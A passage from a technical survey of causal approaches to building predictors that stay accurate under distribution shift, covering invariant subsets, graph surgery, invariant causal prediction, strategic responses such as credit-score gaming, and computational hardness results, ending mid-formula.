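| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the source domain, $K$ is usually 1 when the label $Y$ is −1 or 1, and usually 0 when $Y$ is 0. The surgery predictor's error there is 1/4, while the constant predictor's is 2/3. But if $K = 1$ only when $Y = 0$ in the target domain, the surgery predictor makes the larger of its two possible errors in every row, for an average of 3/4. The constant predictor's error stays at 2/3. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because in a domain where $K$ is always 0 the features contain no information about the label.

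The graph therefore does not determine whether to use $L$. For regression with squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph violating their graphical assumption is compatible with mechanisms for which the stable blanket does not have the lowest worst-case risk. Every graph is also compatible with mechanisms for which the stable blanket does, such as those where the label's parents determine the label exactly.

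The second example also shows a problem with choosing a surgery predictor by its error on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their procedure returns the stable predictor of its kind with the lowest source error, but in this example that predictor has the higher worst-case risk.

### Computing the worst case for each subset

Liu and colleagues study which unshifted features a surgery predictor should condition on. They prove that, under the graphical condition Kühne and colleagues assume, using all of them gives the lowest worst-case squared error among surgery predictors. When the condition fails, using all the stable information can be worse than using only some of it, as in the last example.

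They solve this by computing the worst-case risk of each candidate subset and choosing the subset with the lowest. Only the mechanisms of the shifted features can change, so the computation searches over those mechanisms. It can be limited to deterministic mechanisms because, for given values of a shifted feature's parents, the expected loss under a random mechanism is an average over the feature's possible values, and always choosing the most harmful value is at least as bad. In the table above, where the shifted feature has one parent, averaging the larger error from each of the three rows gives a worst-case risk of 3/4.

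For continuous features, Liu and colleagues represent the harmful rule with a neural network and train it to maximize the predictor's error. They assume that there are no hidden variables and that every mechanism that can shift does so somewhere in the source domains. The source data then determine the mechanisms that cannot shift and can reveal which features are shifted.

With 25 unshifted features there are about 34 million subsets, but many give the same predictor. After an intervention on the shifted features, two subsets are equivalent if they share a set of features that d-separates the label from the rest of both subsets. Only one subset from each equivalent group needs testing. In data on Alzheimer's disease, grouping the subsets this way left 25,307 to test and cut the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The number of groups grows slowly only when most of the graph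 consists of a few chains.

The Alzheimer's task was to predict a score for difficulty with everyday activities, mostly from brain region volumes. Liu and colleagues divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The graph they learned from the data had three shifted brain regions and violated the graphical condition. The subset with the lowest computed worst-case risk had a mean squared error of 0.890 in the worst test group, compared with 1.069 for the surgery predictor with the lowest validation error. Subsets with lower validation error tended to have higher error in the worst group. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the team repeated the random split only three times and the smallest age group had just 27 patients.

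### When people respond to the predictor

Sometimes the predictor itself causes the shift. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets car premiums using the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Suppose both are correlated with claims, but only safety features affect them. Customers who learn how the insurer sets its prices may choose a different colour, which lowers their premium but not their risk, whereas adding safety features would lower both.

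This problem occurs in real credit scoring. Some applicants in the United States pay a company to add them as authorized users of a stranger's well-managed credit card account. The account improves their credit record but does not change how they repay their debts. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit band. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. It later decided to give them less weight, after warnings that ignoring them might break a lending regulation. Leaving out authorized-user accounts hardly changes overall accuracy but reduces it for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

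Kühne and colleagues model these cases as a prediction-intervention game. A leader, such as the insurer, commits to a predictor $f$. A follower sees it and changes the mechanisms of the shifted features to suit the follower's own objective. The single follower can stand for a whole population of people who each make their own choice. If $R_e(f)$ is the leader's expected loss in domain $e$, and $E^*(f)$ contains the domains that are best for the follower, the leader's problem is

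$$\min_f \ \max_{e \in E^*(f)} R_e(f)$$

This problem is hard to solve in general, and the leader may not know what followers want. Kühne and colleagues therefore compare two simple strategies: predicting from the label's parents and predicting from the stable blanket. The stable blanket is at least as good as the parents for two kinds of follower.

An adversarial follower wants to maximize the leader's loss. The stable blanket's loss is no higher than the parents' loss in any domain, so its maximum loss across domains is no higher either.

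Other followers want to raise or lower the average prediction, and may pay a cost for changing their features. For any invariant subset $S$, the average prediction in a domain equals the average label there:

$$E_e[f_S(X)] = E_e[E(Y \mid S)] = E_e[Y]$$

The average is therefore the same whether the leader uses the parents or the stable blanket. If the cost does not depend on the predictor, followers also have the same best responses to both. The stable blanket's loss is no higher than the parents' in any of the resulting domains. In the insurance example, if the predictor is invariant, customers can lower the average premium only by lowering the average rate of claims.

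The order can reverse for other objectives. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, followers minimize the average squared prediction and choose between a domain where the label is 1 half the time and one where it is 1 a third of the time. In the second domain, the stable blanket includes a feature that reveals the label exactly, so its predictions are all 0 or 1 and their average square is 1/3. The average square is only 1/4 in the first domain, so followers choose that one, and the leader's squared error is 1/4. A predictor that uses only the parents always predicts 1/3 in the second domain, with a square of 1/9, so followers choose the second domain and the leader's error is 2/9. The parents do better here because the stable blanket's accuracy in the second domain leads followers to choose the first, where the label is harder to predict.

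If the leader does not know the followers' objective, the worst-case risk over all permitted domains is an upper bound on the loss. This bound can be too conservative, because followers may have no reason to choose the worst domain. Kühne and colleagues describe a predictor with an error of 2/3 in one domain and 4/3 in another, while the stable blanket has an error of 1 in both. Followers who want low predictions choose the domain where the error is 2/3, so the first predictor does better against them, even though the stable blanket has the lower worst-case risk.

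### The price of stability

Even without strategic behaviour, the worst domain may be far from any that a predictor will meet. In the running example, suppose it is known that $c$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. Give $X_2$ a weight of $w$ and divide the rest equally between $X_1$ and $X_3$. The worst-case error is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^2 + w^2(1+b^2)$$

The best weight is $w = 1/(3+2b^2)$, which gives an error of $(1+b^2)/(3+2b^2)$. This is 0.40 for $b = 1$ and about 0.48 for $b = 3$. The error is below the stable blanket's 0.50 for every finite $b$, so giving $X_2$ some weight helps whenever the shift has a known limit, though the benefit soon becomes small as $b$ grows.

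Average performance can favour unstable features even more. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has the same error in every domain when the model is linear with normal noise. An unstable predictor has lower error than this near the source domain and higher error far from it. In a simulation, they drew the strength of one unstable arrow from normal distributions centred on its source value. The unstable predictor had the lower average error up to a standard deviation of about 3.1, which covered two-thirds of the distributions they tried, but its worst error was higher for all of them.

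One proposed compromise is to start with a stable predictor and add unstable features one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the expected error over the domains considered likely. This requires a probability distribution over future shifts, which the graph does not provide. In the simulation, the compromise had the same high worst-case error as the unstable predictor under all but the widest distributions of shifts.

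The invariant predictor can also do better on average if domains differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a label with some fixed causes and one effect, $Z = \gamma Y + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise and the coefficient $\gamma$ varies between domains. If $\gamma$ averages zero, predicting from the causes alone is at least as accurate on average as fitting all the features to pooled source data. If $\gamma$ has a nonzero average, they can guarantee this only when its variance is large enough. With a small variance, $Z$ depends on the label in nearly the same way in every domain, so leaving $Z$ out discards useful information. They found no gain over pooling in a data set of schools, and suspect that the schools were too similar.

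Bicycle rental data illustrate the trade-off. In *A Universal Hierarchy*, Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted the square root of hourly rentals from weather measurements, training on one season and testing on the other three. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, while the unstable model also used temperature and how warm the air felt.

| Mean squared error | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
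| Same season (median) | 41 | 37 |
| Other seasons (average) | 58 | 51 |
| Other seasons (highest minus lowest) | 35 | 105 |

The unstable model was better on average even in new seasons, but its errors varied three times as much. The comparison somewhat favors the stable model, because the team chose that model's two features using held-out data from all four seasons. In deployment, data from the target season would not have been available for that choice.

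### Bounding the error or adapting to the target domain

An analyst who does not want to discard every unstable feature could instead calculate how badly a given predictor might fail. Partial transportability, an approach from 2025, computes bounds on the predictor's target error from source data and a selection diagram, without any target data. In the earlier table for the surgery predictor, if the mechanisms of $Y$ and $L$ are fixed and $K$ may follow any rule, taking the larger error in each row gives an average of 3/4, and taking the smaller gives 1/12. The target error must lie between these values.

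The same question makes sense for any predictor, stable or not, and for graphs with no invariant subset. An analyst could then choose the predictor with the lowest upper bound on target error. Hidden variables make the calculation harder, because several sets of mechanisms may fit the source data equally well, and a valid bound has to allow for all of them. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. For example, if the label's mechanism can change arbitrarily, the source data may put almost no limit on the target error.

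Unlabelled data from the target domain can narrow the range of possible shifts. Environment-adaptive covariate selection, proposed in 2026, uses such data to choose features separately for each new domain. In the running example, $X_2 - X_3 = c + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3$, so the average difference between the two features in the target domain estimates $c$. With 100 unlabelled cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.14. The analyst could use all three features when the estimated shift is smaller than 1.22 and drop $X_2$ when it is larger. If the shift is known to be a constant, subtracting the estimate from $X_2$ would work even better, bringing the error close to 1/3 in every domain.

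This works only if a harmful shift changes the distribution of the features. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the only feature equals the label in the source domain but is its opposite in the target domain. The feature is 1 half the time in both domains, so the unlabelled data look the same, yet a predictor trained on the source domain is wrong every time in the target domain. To know whether a visible change is harmful, or whether the absence of one is reassuring, the analyst needs either a causal graph with some knowledge of the possible shifts or labelled data from several domains where similar shifts have already occurred.

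## What can be guaranteed when the graph is unknown

Without a causal graph, even unlimited source data may not show whether a feature is safe to use. One feature $X$ and the label $Y$ are enough to prove this. Consider two models with independent, normally distributed noise of mean zero:

- $X$ causes $Y$: $X := \varepsilon_X$ and $Y := \tfrac{1}{2}X + \varepsilon_Y$, with noise variances 2 and 1/2.
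- $Y$ causes $X$: $Y := \varepsilon_Y$ and $X := Y + \varepsilon_X$, with both noise variances 1.

In both models, $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with mean zero, $Y$ has variance 1, $X$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The two models therefore produce the same source distribution. The best source predictor is $X/2$, with a mean squared error of 1/2.

Suppose that the mechanism of $X$ adds 2 to its value in the target domain. If $X$ is the cause, the average label rises by 1, and $X/2$ is still the best predictor. If $X$ is the effect, the label doesn't change, and $X/2$ overestimates it by 1 on average.

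| Predictor | Target error if $X$ causes $Y$ | Target error if $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X/2$ | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| $0$ (ignoring $X$) | 2 | 1 |
| $X/2 - 1/2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Unlabelled target data do not help, because $X$ has mean 2 and variance 2 in both cases. The best target predictor is $X/2$ in one case and $X/2 - 1$ in the other. The predictor in the last row of the table is halfway between them, and no predictor has a lower worst-case error. For a shift of size $\delta$, the same argument gives a worst-case error of at least $1/2 + \delta^2/16$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ increases.

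Extra assumptions can distinguish between models that fit the source data equally well. Peters and colleagues list several that other methods use, including non-normal noise, nonlinear effects and equal noise variances. Assuming equal noise variances would select the model in which $Y$ causes $X$, but the source data cannot confirm that assumption.

Labelled data from a second domain are more useful. If $X$ also shifts by 2 there, the average label is 1 when $X$ is the cause and 0 when it is the effect. With 100 labelled cases, the standard error of that average is only 0.1. This works if the second domain shifts $X$ without changing the label's own mechanism.

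### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues extend this comparison to many features. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for the label's parents by testing subsets of the features across labelled domains:

1. For each subset $S$, test whether a linear regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every domain.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
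3. Return the features that belong to every subset kept.

The test has two versions. The first fits the regression to all domains except one, predicts the labels in the remaining domain, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each domain. The second version is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted labels, have the same mean and variance in every domain. This version ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to nonlinear and logistic regression.

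The method comes with a guarantee about the set $\hat S$ that it returns:

$$P\big(\hat S \subseteq \text{parents}(Y)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the set of parents satisfies the hypothesis in step 1, a valid test keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the test keeps this set, every feature common to all the kept subsets must be a parent. The method can therefore return a non-parent only if the test wrongly rejects the set of parents, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets, even if it runs thousands of tests. The guarantee requires a linear model, data on all the parents, no hidden common cause of the label and its parents, and an unchanged mechanism for the label, but not faithfulness.

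The method often returns no features, and the guarantee still holds when it does. With only one domain, the empty set passes, so the intersection is empty. The intersection is also empty in the running example when the source domains shift only $X_2$, because the empty set is invariant. If they shift $X_1$ as well, only $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ are invariant, and with enough data the method returns the true parent, $X_1$.

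For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues give conditions under which unlimited data would reveal all the label's parents. Two sufficient conditions are that each feature has been shifted alone in some domain, or that a single additional domain disturbs the noise of every feature at once. One intervention on one parent can also be enough if every other parent has an arrow into it and the coefficients do not take special values. An intervention on an effect of the label can only show that this feature is not a parent.

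Special values can hide causes even when the interventions look informative. Suppose that

$$A := \varepsilon_A, \qquad B := -A + \varepsilon_B, \qquad Y := A + B + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ have the same distribution. The two effects of $A$ cancel, so $Y = \varepsilon_B + \varepsilon_Y$. Setting $A$ to 0 leaves this unchanged, and setting $B$ to 0 gives $Y = \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_Y$, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes in all three domains, and the method finds neither parent. Here the failure of faithfulness costs discoveries, but it does not create a false one.

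An analyst with a single data set can also create domains by splitting the data on a variable that the label does not affect, such as one that precedes the label in time. The guarantee still holds, although Peters and colleagues leave open when such a split would reveal any causes. Splitting on the label itself or on one of its effects would invalidate the guarantee.

The features the method returns may be a poor choice for prediction. In the graph $C \to P \to Q \to Y$, both $\{P\}$ and $\{Q\}$ are invariant. These sets share no features, so the method returns the empty set, which is not invariant.

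### Choosing the most predictive subset that passes

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run a similar test on every subset, then use the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out source data instead of intersecting all the passing subsets. If the source domains shift only $X_2$ in the running example, this method selects $\{X_1, X_3\}$, the stable blanket, given enough data. If all the source domains are identical, it selects every useful feature, whereas invariant causal prediction would select none.

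A weak test may fail to reject an unstable subset of features. In invariant causal prediction, this error can only shrink the intersection of the accepted subsets. But a search for the most predictive accepted subset may select the unstable one, because unstable features often lower the source error.

Suppose two source domains in the running example have $c = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, with 50 held-out cases each. If pooled least squares uses all three features, the average residual differs between the domains by 0.16, while individual residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.58. A test at the 5% level that compares the averages would miss this difference about 70% of the time, so the search would usually keep all three features. If $c = 3$ in the target domain, the predictor using all three has an error of about 1.1, compared with 0.5 for the predictor using $\{X_1, X_3\}$. With 500 held-out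 cases per source domain, the test would detect the difference about 99% of the time.

The test's threshold therefore controls how the method behaves. Near 0, every subset passes and the method amounts to ordinary pooled regression. Near 1, none passes, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fall back on predicting the average label. (In their experiments, they use the subset with the highest p-value instead.)

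Even with a perfect test, the search can select the wrong features if shifts happen to cancel in the source domains. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ shift by equal and opposite amounts in every source domain, as in the earlier example, the search selects all three features. A predictor that uses all three is no longer stable if only $X_2$ shifts in the target domain.

A more basic limit is that the source domains may not contain the shift that occurs in the target domain. If $X_2$ shifts across the source domains but $X_3$ never does, the search selects $\{X_1, X_3\}$. A target domain that adds $d$ to $X_3$ then raises the error to $1/2 + d^2/4$. Kühne and colleagues note that even infinite data from the source domains would not solve this problem.

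Subbaswamy and Saria give a possible example from medicine. A pneumonia model is trained on chest X-rays from hospitals that use different equipment but the same imaging protocols. Its developers may find a predictor that is invariant across these hospitals without knowing that it depends on the protocols. The model could then make arbitrarily bad predictions at a hospital with a different protocol, such as one that takes more of its X-rays from the front.

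As a cautious alternative, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions from every subset that passes the test. If a transferable subset exists and the test is valid, its predictions are included with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When $X_3$ shifts by $d$, the predictions from $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ differ by $d/2$ on average, so they would visibly disagree after a large shift, but the analyst would still not know which to trust.

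### Averaging over subsets

Stabilized regression, the method that Pfister and colleagues propose, combines the subsets that pass:

$$\hat f(X) = \sum_S \hat w_S\, \hat f_S(X_S), \qquad \sum_S \hat w_S = 1$$

A subset gets a positive weight only if it appears stable across the source domains and sufficiently predictive. The cut-off for predictiveness comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to estimate how much its accuracy varies by chance. Several subsets may be equally good, and Pfister and colleagues report that averaging over them improves performance when data are limited. Kühne and colleagues, who adapt the method to classification, add that a mistake in the invariance test can matter more when the predictor depends on a single subset.

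In the running example, suppose $\{X_1, X_3\}$ passes correctly, the full set of three features passes by mistake, and each subset gets a weight of 1/2. The combined predictor has an error of $3/8 + c^2/36$. At $c = 3$ this is 0.625, compared with 1.33 for the unstable subset alone and 0.5 for the stable one. Averaging halves the unstable subset's bias from the shift, so the bias adds only a quarter as much to the squared error. Averaging gives no protection if every subset with a positive weight shares the same instability.

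### Inferring invariance without target labels

The methods above compare labelled domains and rely on the assumption that their findings extend to the target domain. Magliacane and colleagues try to derive this instead of assuming it. They use joint causal inference, which pools all the domains into one data set and adds variables that record how the domains differ, such as the laboratory or the dose of a drug. One of these variables, the domain node $C$, separates source from target cases. The labels are missing in the target domain, so the analyst can't test directly whether $Y$ is independent of $C$ given $S$.

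The analyst can, however, test independences among the features in all domains, and between the features and the label in the source domains. Under the assumptions about faithfulness and the domain node discussed earlier, each result rules out some graphs. If $S$ separates $C$ from $Y$ in every graph that remains, then $S$ is invariant, and the analyst doesn't need to know which of those graphs is correct.

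The two-variable example shows how this works. Suppose the source data come from two laboratories, recorded in a variable $L$, and the target cases received a drug. In the source data, $L$ and $Y$ are dependent, but they become independent given $X$. If $Y$ caused $X$, or a hidden variable caused both, $X$ would be a collider between $L$ and $Y$, and conditioning on it would make them dependent. The graph must therefore be

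$$L \to X \to Y.$$

By assumption, the drug has no direct effect on the label $Y$, so it can affect $Y$ only through $X$. The set $\{X\}$ is therefore invariant between treated and untreated cases, even though no treated case has a label and the drug may change $X$ in ways that neither laboratory did.

A failure of faithfulness can reverse this conclusion. Let $L$ be 0 or 1, and suppose that the label is in fact the cause:

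$$Y := L + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X := Y + L + \varepsilon_X$$

With noise variances of 1, the average of $Y$ given $X$ is $X/2$ in both laboratories, and the variance around it is 1/2. $Y$ is therefore independent of $L$ given $X$, as it would be if $X$ were the cause. The method would accept $\{X\}$, and a drug that added 2 to $X$ would again raise the error from 1/2 to 3/2. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but with limited data a test can also miss a weak dependence.

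The assumption that $C$ has no direct effect on the label $Y$ is sometimes testable, despite the missing labels. Magliacane and colleagues show that it holds if some descendant $D$ of the label is independent of $C$ given a set of variables that the label does not affect. A direct effect of $C$ on $Y$ would also reach $D$, and conditioning on such a set could not block it. In the running example, $X_3$ has the same distribution in both domains. If the analyst knows that $X_3$ is an effect of the label, this is evidence that the domain does not directly affect the label.

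Checking every subset in this way is slow. Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, prove under closely related assumptions that searching within the label's Markov blanket is enough, even with hidden common causes. Their algorithm includes the domain variables when it looks for the blanket. If the blanket contains no domain variables, all its features are safe to use together. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a subset of the blanket given which the label is independent of the domain, and abstains if it finds none. They note that blankets in many practical models have at most ten members, which leaves no more than 1,024 subsets.

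The algorithm can separate stable from unstable features only if the labelled data come from more than one domain. In the running example, a search for the Markov blanket using only source-domain data would return $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$, because those data cannot show which child will shift.

### Learning a class of graphs

Subbaswamy and Saria's I-SPEC learns most of the graph from data and relies on the user for the missing information about shifts. It first pools labelled data from several domains and adds the domain as a variable that no other variable can cause. It then runs FCI, an existing algorithm that uses independence tests to learn a partial ancestral graph. This graph represents every causal structure that implies the same independences, including structures with hidden common causes. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead or a tail if all these structures agree on it, and a circle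 if they do not.

The user then declares which variables may shift. The candidates are the possible children of the domain node in the learned graph, but the user can add shifts that did not occur in the source data or leave out those that seem harmless. For the pneumonia model, the developers could declare imaging protocols as well as equipment, if the data include both.

Finally, the method searches for the most accurate surgery predictor that intervenes on all the declared variables. It accepts a predictor only if one formula gives the correct result for every structure in the class. If the class contains the true structure, the predictor is stable under all the declared shifts. The developers therefore know which shifts the predictor protects against, which they could not learn from invariance across data sets alone. The guarantee depends on faithfulness, correct independence tests and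 a complete list of shifts.

Requiring agreement across the whole class can leave no usable predictor. With a single source domain in the two-variable example, the learned graph has a circle at each end of the edge between $X$ and $Y$. If $X$ may shift, surgery needs $P(Y \mid do(X))$. This equals $P(Y \mid X)$ when $X$ causes $Y$ without a hidden common cause, but equals $P(Y)$ when $Y$ causes $X$. The data fit both cases, so the method cannot return a stable predictor. Returning none is correct because the shift could make either predictor wrong.

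### The cost of searching

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets to search. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report that their full search took 0.067 seconds with 6 features and 1.57 seconds with 10. If each subset took as long as in the 10-feature search, 30 features would take about 19 days and 40 would take more than 50 years.

Several shortcuts reduce this cost but add assumptions or weaken the guarantee:

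- Invariant causal prediction can stop as soon as the empty set passes, or when the subsets that have passed have no feature in common. To return any feature at all, it still has to finish the search.
- An upper limit on the number of parents helps considerably. With 100 features and at most three parents, there are 166,751 subsets to test instead of about $10^{30}$.
- Preselecting features with a sparse regression such as the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, works if it retains all the parents. If it does so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the coverage guarantee falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.
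- A greedy search adds or removes one feature at a time. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' version took 1.21 seconds with 30 features, but has no theoretical guarantee.

A newer heuristic, from *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a generative model to propose feature subsets and favours those with low and similar loss across domains. But similar loss is not the same as invariance, as the earlier example of a disease in young and old people showed.

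Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that no shortcut can work efficiently for every problem, unless a famous conjecture is false. Their paper, *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, studies a simplified question about two domains. The input consists of exact population quantities for each domain $e$:

$$\Sigma^{(e)} = E_e[XX^\top], \qquad u^{(e)} = E_e[XY]$$

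Here $X$ is the vector of all features, and both matrices $\Sigma^{(e)}$ are positive definite. For a subset $S$, the least-squares coefficients in domain $e$ are $\beta^{(e,S)} = (\Sigma^{(e)}_S)^{-1}u^{(e)}_S$, with zeros for the features outside $S$. The question is whether any non-empty subset satisfies

$$\beta^{(1,S)} = \beta^{(2,S)} \neq 0.$$

With a single feature, it is easy to check whether the regression coefficient is the same in both domains. In the two-variable example, a shift of 2 raises $E[X^2]$ from 2 to 6. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $E[XY]$ rises from 1 to 3, so the coefficient stays at 1/2. If $Y$ causes $X$, then $E[XY]$ stays at 1, so the coefficient falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

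Gu and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard for an arbitrary number of features. Their proof converts 3SAT, a standard logic problem about assigning true or false to variables, into a question about invariant subsets. An algorithm that always answered the question in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

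The problem remains NP-hard even when the domains differ enough to identify the right answer. Gu and colleagues' condition for this concerns spurious features that help predict the noise left over by the invariant relationship. Any subset containing such a feature must have different coefficients in at least two domains. The difficulty therefore remains even with enough data and only one valid answer. They also show that it remains when the goal is accurate prediction rather than finding the exact subset. If P ≠ NP, the error of an efficient algorithm may shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

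This is a worst-case result, so many practical problems may be much easier. Testing one proposed subset requires only two regressions, and when the graph is known, one can find the stable blanket from the arrows without searching over subsets. The result also concerns equal regression coefficients, which is a weaker requirement than an invariant $P(Y \mid S)$.

Gu and colleagues propose a relaxation that replaces the choice of a subset with a penalty:

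$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} E_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of source domains, and the weight $w_k(j)$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary across them when feature $j$ is included. $k$ controls how much computation is used to find the weights, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives pooled least squares. A large enough $\gamma$ gives the invariant solution, provided the weights are good enough to identify it. A small $k is enough when the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure, even if the analyst doesn't know that structure. Without it, $k$ may have to rise to the number of features, which makes the computation exponential again.

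In the running example, suppose that $c$ has mean zero and variance $V$ across source domains, and that only $X_2$ has a nonzero weight, equal to 1. The coefficient of $X_2$ is then

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3+2V} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

and zero for any larger $\gamma$. The penalty therefore moves the predictor gradually from pooled least squares to the stable blanket. Gu and colleagues show that each value of $\gamma$ is optimal against a particular set of possible shifts, but choosing between these sets again requires knowledge of the target domain.

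### When the data can reveal the spurious features

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much data and variety between domains are needed to remove spurious correlations. They divide the feature space into an invariant part with $k$ dimensions and a spurious part with the remaining $d-k$. Each dimension can be a combination of recorded features, not just a single one.

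Zhou and colleagues' computational result concerns samples instead of exact population quantities. They construct problems with a single invariant direction. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a polynomial number of samples, but any polynomial-time method that found it would violate the assumption that a certain sparse predictive direction is hard to find in randomly generated data. Related conjectures about finding hidden clusters in networks motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them. In their construction, the only added feature that shifts is a noisy multiple of the label, which is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes across domains. The difficulty comes from finding the sparse direction, which would be just as hard within one domain. The result therefore shows that recovering an invariant predictor can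 be hard, but it does not show that spurious features cause the difficulty.

Their statistical results say more about domains. In the model they analyse in most detail, the invariant features determine the label up to noise, and the spurious features are effects of the label:

$$X_{\text{spurious}} = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$$

Domains differ only in the vector $\mu_e$. If $\mu_e$ is the same in every domain, no amount of data can identify the invariant part. If the differences between these vectors span all $d-k$ spurious dimensions, the invariant part is identifiable except in special cases of cancellation. A set of $m$ domains provides at most $m-1$ independent differences, so this condition requires at least $d-k+1$ domains. With $d = 20$ features and an invariant part of dimension $k = 4$, it requires at least 17. Fewer domains can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler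 way.

The amount of data required also depends on how strongly the domains differ. Let $\Delta$ measure the largest change in a spurious feature's average between domains, among cases with the same invariant features. Under further regularity conditions, including that the domains vary enough in every spurious direction, the critical number of cases per domain is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\Delta^2}.$$

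Every method has a substantial worst-case error when the number of cases is well below this number. With well over this number, some method can recover the invariant part with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, though it may be slow. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of cases needed, so a few very different domains can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also show that efficient recovery is possible when the invariant part involves only a few features, or when a matrix comparing the domains clearly separates invariant from spurious directions. Recovery is also easier if spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change while those of invariant features do not, or if the two groups are uncorrelated within each domain.

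One suggested quick check is to calculate how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across domains. This relies on the assumption that the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain. In the two-variable example where $X$ causes $Y$, raising the variance of $X$ from 2 to 6 raises its correlation with $Y$ from 0.71 to 0.87, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. An analyst who discarded features with unstable correlations would therefore discard $X$, the cause of $Y$.

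## Controlled tests: simulations and laboratory interventions

An experimenter who causes a shift knows which mechanism changed and by how much, and can check whether an invariant predictor keeps its accuracy as the theorems imply. But the test can't show in general whether that stability is worth the accuracy lost on unshifted data, because the answer depends largely on how large a shift the experimenter chose.

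### One changing coefficient

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested graph surgery on a simulated version of the aspirin example, with aspirin use ($A$), chest pain ($X$) and unrecorded smoking ($K$) as continuous variables:

$$K := \varepsilon_K, \qquad Y := w_1K + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad A := w_2K + \varepsilon_A, \qquad X := w_3Y + w_4A + \varepsilon_X$$

The noise terms are normal with variance 0.01, and each run draws the coefficients from a standard normal distribution. Only $w_2$, the effect of smoking on prescriptions, differs between domains.

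Pooled least squares used both features and 10,000 cases from ten source domains, and the subset search by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the same data. Surgery used only 1,000 cases from a single domain, but it also had the correct graph. The team tested all three in 100 target domains, with $w_2$ evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

Least squares had the lowest error in target domains close to the source domains, but its error grew quickly in more distant ones, while surgery's error stayed level. The subset search should have chosen the empty set, the only invariant subset here, but in 70% of runs it kept both features and so gave the same predictions as least squares. When it did choose the empty set, it was stable but less accurate than surgery.

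To see the size of the trade-off, suppose the other three coefficients are 1 and an ordinary predictor is trained in one source domain with $w_2 = 1$. Its error in a target domain is then $\big(14 + (w_2-2)^2\big)/25$ times the noise variance, where $w_2$ is the target domain's value.

| $w_2$ in the target domain | Ordinary predictor | Surgery | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 |
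| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −5 | 2.52 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −100 | 417 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the source domain, surgery's error is about 11% higher. It has the lower error when $w_2$ is below 0.37 or above 3.63.

The test range strongly favours stable predictors. About 95% of source coefficients fall between −2 and 2, but only two of the 100 target domains have coefficients in that range. Results that combine all the target domains therefore describe shifts far beyond the source data. Surgery also had information that the other methods lacked, so the comparison does not show how well surgery would perform with a guessed graph.

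In a second simulation, the team varied $w_1$ between −10 and 10, so that the label's mechanism shifted and no feature subset was invariant. Surgery was again stable, while least squares again did best near the source domains. The surgery predictor solves the chest pain equation for the label, giving $\hat Y = (X - w_4A)/w_3$. Its error is the noise variance divided by $w_3^2$, whatever the value of $w_1$. If chest pain depends only weakly on the label, with $w_3 = 0.1$, the error is 100 units in every domain. At $w_1 = 1$ the label's variance is only 2 units, so predicting its average would be far better.

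### An opponent who chooses the shift

Kühne and colleagues simulated their prediction-intervention game with five features. The label has two parents, $P_1$ and $P_2$, an unshifted child $U$ and a shifted child $T$, which has an effect $W$ of its own. In the linear version,

$$
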